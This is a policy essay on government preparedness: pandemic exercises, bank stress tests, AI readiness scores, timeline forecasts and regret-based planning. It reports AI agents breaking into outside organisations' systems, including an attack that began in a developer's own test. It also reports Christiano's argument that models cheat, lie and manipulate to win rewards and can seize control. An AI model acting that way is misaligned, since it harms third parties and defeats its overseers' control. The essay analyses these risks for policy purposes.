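A government can hold a serious rehearsal and get little from it, as Britain did with Exercise Cygnus, one of its major pandemic exercises before COVID-19. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the three-day exercise in October 2016 had more than 950 participants, who rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

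After Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, the organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One lesson was about the support social care would need if hospitals moved patients there to free beds. In spring 2020 English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a COVID-19 test.

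Ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but the minutes of their meeting didn't include the main conclusion. They agreed to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission and at whether non-essential workers should stay at home. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and left both ideas out of its work plan. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, during the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

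Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had been reassured that "essentially everything was in hand" because a board existed to handle it. An exercise can make a country less safe if ministers assume the follow-up work is being done because a committee exists to do it.

Local bodies could hardly have acted on the lessons by themselves. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part. The Local Government Association got the report in 2020, through another organisation's legal action.

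Even if officials had fully implemented all 22 lessons, Cygnus would have left large gaps in preparedness. The exercise began when the virus was already widespread, so nobody practised stopping it. None of the exercises the Inquiry examined rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. The head of the government's emergency planning unit testified that the unit didn't have the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry accepted that exercises are costly, but considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable after the outbreaks of SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases.

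Preparation unrelated to pandemics may have helped. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, said that planning for a no-deal Brexit had made the government "match fit" because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to other work. His account is consistent with the finding that general capacity predicted results better than pandemic plans did, but he was defending his own priorities and so is not the most reliable source.

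### Bank stress tests

A *stress test* estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is the bank's own cushion against losses. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets.

In the harsher of two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009, house prices fell by 22 percent that year, and unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. Regulators estimated that in that case the 19 companies would lose about $600 billion over two years. In May they published the results for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

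The banks had a month to submit a plan and six months to find the money. The Treasury promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough from investors. Nine of the ten managed without it, and the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, took more government money. Confidence in the banks recovered over the same months. The test probably contributed, but the Federal Reserve was supporting the economy in other ways, so nobody can say how much the test helped.

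Ministers learned from Cygnus that the country's plans were insufficient. From the bank test, each company that fell short learned how much money it had to raise and by when. Regulators had the legal power to make banks act and could use the banks' own confidential data. Investors could read the results, so a bank that did nothing would also have lost their trust. The Treasury's money was just as important, because it let regulators announce a shortfall knowing that it could be filled. A health ministry that publishes a shortage of 10,000 nurses, with no budget to hire them, mainly exposes itself to criticism.

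Publishing results isn't enough if the test is too easy. In July 2010 European regulators tested 91 banks and found that seven needed €3.5 billion in extra capital between them. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the Irish government was negotiating an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks.

American regulators later made the tests a regular part of setting large banks' capital requirements. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic on 1 May. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were very low, and the bonds lost value as the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to about 4.5 percent within a year.

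The Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had no such rise in interest rates. Both described a deep recession with short-term rates near zero. None of the three failed banks took part in the 2022 test, so it didn't directly mislead anyone about them. But including Silicon Valley Bank might have made things worse. Low interest rates keep up the value of old bonds, so the bank could have passed a severe test of the wrong danger, much as British officials prepared for influenza. In 2024 the Federal Reserve added exploratory tests with rising rates, but these didn't affect how much capital a bank had to hold.

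### Scores for governments and AI companies

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Its 2024 edition ranked the United States first among 188 governments, scored on 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The indicators included whether a country had a national AI strategy and how many large technology start-ups it had.

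The index mostly concerns how ready a government is to use AI in public services. It provides little information about whether a department could switch off a harmful system. The same is true of the OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators that Tran reviewed.

No published study appears to have checked the Oxford Insights scores against later results, and one that counted only reported failures could repeat the early mistakes made with COVID-19. Suppose one government runs 200 AI systems, 12 of which harm people, and it finds and reports 10 of those. Another runs 20 systems, 8 of which harm people, and reports 1. Only 6 percent of the first government's systems harm people, compared with 40 percent of the second's, but the first looks ten times worse if judged by reported failures.

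The AI Safety Index grades AI companies from A to F. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts uses them to grade each company. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, information sharing and plans for controlling much more powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five got some form of D.

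The experts judge mostly what a company says and publishes, because they can't inspect its test environments. The institute, which has strong views on how dangerous AI is, chooses the questions and the panel. Readers who disagree with those views can still look at the grades for each area separately.

Nobody appears to have tested these grades against outcomes either. In 2026, the two top-graded companies both reported that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. This doesn't show that the index is worthless or that good grades are a warning sign, because these companies build some of the most capable agents and test them heavily. Companies that share information also get better grades and reveal more accidents. A fair comparison would count break-ins per hour of agent activity and have outsiders look for the ones companies missed.

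A test of whether the AI Safety Index's grades predict incidents would include only eight companies. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, compared with about 0.15 among 183 countries. It will probably take several years of grades and incidents to learn whether the index predicts anything.

### What the AI exercises got right about 2026

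The exercises that RAND and its partners ran before the summer of 2026 can at least be set beside what happened next.

| Difficulty in the exercises | What happened in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Officials relied on the developer for information | Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal after 84 days; outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's cooperation | Close |
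| Players couldn't tell who was behind an attack | OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible four days after Hugging Face announced the breach | Partial |
| Officials lacked an agreed threshold for a crisis | No public account shows whether officials lost time over this | Unknown |
| Ministers were reluctant to act against a national champion | The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release | Poor |

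The match may be poor because ministers in the exercise had publicly funded the company, whereas parts of the American government were already fighting Anthropic. But if that difference excuses the misses, the hits should get equally strict scrutiny. The prediction that the government will depend on the developer would fit most incidents with a privately owned model. A difficulty that occurs in 80 percent of all crises will appear in three out of three about half the time, whether or not the exercise had any predictive value.

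The real events also began differently from the scenarios. The attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's own test rather than from criminals or an agent at large, and it killed nobody. In the Medicare case, the Australian government didn't know there was a problem for twelve weeks, a failure that an exercise starting with a briefing can't reproduce.

None of this shows whether rehearsing improves performance. Shamir and colleagues worked with European officials, but Australia had to deal with the intrusion. No two similar governments, one rehearsed and one not, have faced the same incident. It seems justified to conclude only that the exercises identified dependence on developers as a problem before it became obvious. Designers could make the next comparison more informative by writing down specific predictions, such as "the government will hear of the next serious incident more than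 two weeks after the developer does".

### A specification for a useful test

A government that wanted to know whether it could handle an AI incident could borrow from all of these cases. The test would have five features:

1. **No warning.** Testers choose a date within a six-month window and plant a clue, such as a strange set of logins to a health database, then wait to see who notices. A few senior people know, so that they can stop the test if it causes trouble. They need a reliable way to do so. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii mistook an unannounced drill for a real attack and sent the public a missile alert, which took 38 minutes to correct.
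2. **Varied scenarios.** Outsiders write ten or more and draw one by lot. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted a "red team" of non-governmental experts to challenge the planning of exercises. Some scenarios should be ones that officials think unlikely, since the rise in interest rates and the coronavirus were both missing from the main plans.
3. **Measured times.** Testers record how long staff take to notice the clue, reach someone with authority, get an answer from the developer and shut the system off. The agency sets a target for each beforehand. After a real incident, anyone can compare its times with those in the test, a check that AI readiness scores still lack.
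4. **Published results.** Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Inquiry wanted findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six. An AI agency could withhold the details of a weakness until it had fixed it, but publish the times at once.
5. **A duty to repair.** Each failure gets a named official, a budget, a deadline and a second test. Someone outside the department has to confirm the repair. The Inquiry's chair considered an independent statutory body for preparedness the most important of her ten recommendations, and Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, describes how the government avoided creating one. There should also be a cost to doing nothing. For example, a department that missed its deadline might have to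 stop adopting new AI systems until it passed.

A full test of this kind is expensive, and the Inquiry asked for a national pandemic exercise only every three years. But parts of it cost almost nothing. For example, an official can call a developer's emergency number at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and record how long it takes to reach someone who can stop an AI agent.

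## Choosing what to prepare when the date is unknown

No government can afford every useful preparation at once, and the right choice depends partly on when transformative AI will arrive, which nobody knows. Ringing a developer's emergency number at night to check that someone answers makes sense whether the technology is two years away or twenty. A ten-year programme to train AI inspectors is harder to justify if the technology may arrive before most of them have finished.

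### What the forecasters are predicting

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually a range of dates with a probability for each. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), one of the shortest timelines, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This means AI good enough that a developer would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

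Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put a 50 percent chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He and his colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

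This is serious evidence, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot. Lifland and his colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4 percent. That is a reason to trust the model's dates less, whether they are early or late.

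The panel surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected a much longer wait. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047.

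The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

In late October 2026, the median forecast for the first "general AI system" was November 2030 among about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Together they gave a 50% chance to a date between March 2028 and October 2036. In August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had been July 2032.

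| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a developer's researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system that passes several set tests | Median November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at a limited cost | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

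All three could be right. A developer might replace its researchers in 2027 with a system that still can't do an insurance lawyer's job. The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a system to pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It also requires the system to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, which takes robotic skill that an AI researcher wouldn't need. The institute's panel has to be persuaded that AGI exists, which may take years for some members.

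Transformative AI matters to institutions because of its effect on the economy or the government, but each of these forecasts describes only what a system can do.

The forecasters' records don't settle whom to believe. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. The institute's experts instead underestimated progress. They expected the best model's time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed groups of forecasters and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

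### Three dates and three plans

Suppose a government thinks transformative AI will arrive in 2, 7 or 20 years. It can create emergency powers now, start a ten-year programme to build public expertise, or wait for better evidence. The scores below show how much good each plan would do, and **every score and probability is invented**. The first set of probabilities for the three dates is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the second is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

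| Plan | 2 years | 7 years | 20 years | Expected value, first set | Expected value, second set | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers now | 50 | 40 | 20 | 35 | 42 | 65 |
| Ten-year expertise programme | 5 | 60 | 80 | 51.5 | 31 | 45 |
| Waiting for evidence | 0 | 50 | 85 | 49 | 27 | 50 |
| Half the effort on each of the first two | 27.5 | 50 | 50 | 43.25 | 36.5 | 35 |

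A plan's *expected value* is the sum of its scores in each future, with each score multiplied by the probability of that future. Under the first set of probabilities, the expected value of emergency powers is 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 35. A government that picks the plan with the highest expected value would choose the expertise programme under the first set and emergency powers under the second.

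That choice doesn't require an exact probability. If the relative probabilities of the two later dates stay as they were in the first set, emergency powers have a higher expected value than the expertise programme once the chance of a two-year arrival exceeds about 49 percent. Advisers who put that chance at 10 and 40 percent would therefore recommend the same plan. But expected value can hide a large risk of failure, since the expertise programme has the highest expected value under the first set and is nearly worthless in three cases out of ten.

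*Regret* is the gap between what a plan achieves in one future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. If AI arrives in two years, the expertise programme scores 5 and emergency powers would have scored 50, so the programme's regret is 45. Of the three single plans, a government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should pick the expertise programme. Splitting the effort reduces the largest regret further, to 35.

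This rule avoids arguments over probability by ignoring it, so its recommendation would be the same if the chance of a two-year arrival were one in a thousand. The recommendation also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the list also included an immediate halt to frontier training, which scores 75 if AI arrives in two years and nothing otherwise. The halt would be rejected because its largest regret is 85, the worst of all the plans. But including it raises the best available score in the two-year future to 75, which increases the expertise programme's largest regret to 70 and leaves that of emergency powers at 65. Emergency powers would then rank first among the single plans.

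The split looks attractive because of the table's assumption that half the effort does half the good, but a half-finished law may do no good. If half the effort produced no usable emergency power, the split's largest regret would be 47.5, and the government would do better to put everything into expertise.

### When effort counts for more, and when it comes too late

A short timeline can make each person's work more valuable, because few others will have acted. Barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how others use AI chips, by an optimistic count in an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Ten more would enlarge the field by a fifth. If similar scarcity doubled the score of emergency powers in the two-year future, their expected value under the first set would rise from 35 to 50, almost level with expertise. But there may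 also be too little time to do the work properly. If haste halved the score instead, the expected value would fall to 27.5.

Some preparation has to start now, even if transformative AI is a long way off. For example, an agency can't hire someone with eight years' experience of inspecting AI developers unless inspections began at least eight years earlier.

Waiting keeps other options open only if a government can use them in time. In the example, waiting scores 50 if AI arrives in seven years, which assumes that convincing evidence comes early enough to act on. If the evidence came a year before the technology, a government that needed more than three years to pass a law, as the EU did with its AI Act, would gain nothing by waiting. The expected value of waiting would then drop from 49 to 34.

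Another year will not necessarily make the date clearer either. When a reader asked, a member of the AI Futures Project said that uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and others in the US Capitol in September 2025. The participants broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. This seems right for training inspectors and rehearsing emergencies, but less so for detailed rules, because the people writing them would have to guess at the technology.

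### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* for choices of this kind. A planner who uses it doesn't begin by agreeing on probabilities. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Take a plan that somebody already favours.
2. Run it through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of futures, varying everything that is uncertain.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
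4. Change the plan to do better in those futures, and run it again.
5. Show the people who must decide what each version gains and gives up.

Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves an area east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term water plan tended to fail when rainfall declined, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced water imports. Even if managers disagreed about how likely that combination was, they could look for additions that would help in those conditions and cost little if they never arose, and postpone the expensive ones until their measurements showed a need.

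The invented table allows a simple version of the same exercise. Suppose the government wants a score of at least 30 whenever AI arrives. All four plans fail. Three score too low if AI arrives in two years, and the emergency powers plan scores too low if it takes twenty. We can use these failures to design a fifth plan, which puts 60 percent of the effort into emergency powers and the rest into expertise. It scores 32, 48 and 44, so it passes.

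The method is weaker for AI because nobody can model what an AI regulator would achieve as well as hydrologists can model a river basin. A thousand simulated futures can all share one wrong assumption. Still, asking where a favoured plan fails is useful even without a good model. It would quickly show, for example, that a training programme whose first graduates arrive in 2032 fails if they are needed sooner.

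### IFP's 23 low-regret recommendations

A *low-regret measure* is one that is worth having, or was at least cheap, across most plausible timelines. IFP drew up its list after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. It wanted measures that meet five criteria:

1. They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
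2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. They don't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the list. He wrote in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give governments, especially the US government, more options.

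The pandemic proposal passes easily. IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year sequencing genetic material from travellers, wastewater and patients to look for unfamiliar pathogens. This would also be useful in a natural outbreak, as would the early warning that players in RAND's exercises wanted.

IFP would also give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Expert staff would be useful on almost any timeline. The fifth criterion is harder to meet, because IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside developers, hold contracts with them and advise on export controls. Like embedded auditors, those officials could become too friendly with the companies. They could also use their access to pressure a company, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 makes that danger hard to dismiss.

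The value of the verification proposals depends more on whether countries ever agree to limits. The proposals include prizes for proving what a data centre is running without revealing the company's secrets. The funder pays a prize only if somebody solves the problem. If countries never agree to limits, much of the resulting technology will sit unused. If they want an agreement before the technology is ready, IFP expects that they will have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. The second outcome seems enough worse than the first to justify paying for the work now.

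IFP also asks companies to voluntarily publish more about how they automate their research. It considers the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable. Anthropic took a different view three months later, when McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right and the timeline is short, publishing such details could cause considerable regret.

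The measures meant to extend America's lead over China fit the label least well. They include tighter controls on chip-making equipment and federal action to ensure that companies can build data centres. Anyone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would regret both. Export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and lifting them later would not undo that. A federal law that overrode the voters who backed local limits on data centres in November might cost the Treasury nothing and still lose the politicians who passed it a lot of support.

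Measures that each need few resources can still compete for the same people. CAISI appears in seven of the 23 headings, and would help to write guidelines, lead a verification consortium, run prizes and protect model weights, among other work. If it starts all seven jobs before it has hired enough staff, it may do each of them badly.

The third criterion covers the regret a measure would cause if the danger turned out to be small, but a measure can cause as much regret by achieving too little when the danger is large. In the worked example, the expertise programme has a regret of 0 or 5 on the two longer timelines and 45 on the short one. A government could carry out every recommendation on IFP's list and still not have decided what to do if a developer automated its research next year. IFP asks CAISI to draft thresholds and responses for that event, but doesn't commit anyone to following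 them. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. That is honest, but it leaves the most consequential choice for later, when there may be less time to make it.

### A normal technology, or a reason to slow down now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would decline to make that choice, for good reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but companies then have to build reliable products from it, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work around those products. American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors because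 owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence automatically brings power. They argue that an AI system can do only what people let it do, and they expect businesses and regulators to insist on control before handing over anything important. They therefore favour *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over drastic precautions such as restricting who may have powerful models. Such restrictions could concentrate AI in a few hands and leave everyone dependent on a few defences. They have argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, so they would not accept the expected values in the table as a reason to act.

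Paul Christiano accepts much of that last point but draws the opposite conclusion. He was head of safety at CAISI until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also said that no model or set of past cases can provide such a number, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

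Christiano argues that developers train models by rewarding high scores, and that the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks society should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

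The two sides can read that attack differently without disputing the facts. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook can point out that the agents killed nobody and that better isolation and monitoring would probably have stopped them. Christiano can reply that a well-resourced developer had not managed ordinary isolation and monitoring. The attack also weakens the argument from slow adoption. Hospitals may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, but an agent that escapes from a developer's own test can carry out an attack before then.

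METR's findings about faster research at Anthropic don't show that an AI system could overpower a government. Christiano's case needs further steps involving hacking, persuasion, robots or new weapons, and each is uncertain. A slowdown would also delay useful medicines and software, and someone would need the power to enforce it.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, setting out what they agreed on. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and more government capacity to follow AI development, and did not want AI to control critical systems. Christiano also calls for transparency and shared safety standards. Wiblin, who wants a slowdown too, thinks both political parties might support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and proper funding for CAISI.

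| Measure | Why it helps if AI is a normal technology | Why it helps if a takeover is possible soon |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Regulators learn which harms actually happen | Officials hear about a loss of control inside a developer |
| Technical staff in government | Agencies buy and regulate AI competently | Someone can tell when a slowdown is necessary |
| Better defences for networks and against pandemics | Ordinary criminals and natural outbreaks do less damage | Rogue agents have fewer ways to do harm |
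| People in charge of critical systems | Fewer automated mistakes go uncorrected | AI systems have less power to take |

The overlap is considerable and gives legislators a place to start, but it may be smaller than it looks, because people who support the same measure can disagree about its scale and timing. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades might be satisfied with an incident office that has ten staff and opens by 2028, while someone who fears a takeover next year would want a hundred people by spring. The two camps still disagree about halting training, and usually about whether governments should license models or restrict the release of their weights.

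Wiblin suggests that advocates of a slowdown draft good legislation before they have the votes to pass it, because he expects that a shocking incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. Sceptics also have a reason to help, since a law written in a panic is likely to be broader than one they helped to write in advance.

### Judging a measure before the event

If a government prepares and nothing happens, critics will call the money wasted. But nobody can tell from a quiet year whether the preparation prevented the event, the event is still coming, or the fear was mistaken.

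A period without transformative AI is some evidence about which forecasts to trust. Suppose one adviser gave a 60 percent chance of transformative AI within two years, another gave 30 percent, and two years pass without it. The first adviser had given that outcome a 40 percent chance and the second 70 percent, so someone who trusted both equally at the start should now put about 64 percent on the second being the better guide. This doesn't show that the first adviser's forecast was unreasonable.

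The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how to separate a sensible preparation from a mistaken one. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain in February, and President Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The government had vaccinated more than 40 million people when it stopped in December, after reports that the vaccine could in rare cases cause a paralysing illness. The pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next administration, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have made and stored the vaccine while watching for the virus to spread.

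By that standard, a decision should be judged on what officials knew at the time, how burdensome the measure was, and whether a less burdensome one would have kept the option open. Passing a standby power that nobody ever uses can therefore be a good decision. Using the power on weak evidence can be a bad decision, even if an incident happens to follow.

They can also check, without waiting for a disaster, whether the measure produced the intended ability. If Congress gave CAISI its $84 million, the same law could require the centre to be able, within 18 months, to examine three new models at once and report on each in 30 days. If the centre spent the money and still needed four months per model, it would have failed, even if nothing had gone wrong in those 18 months.
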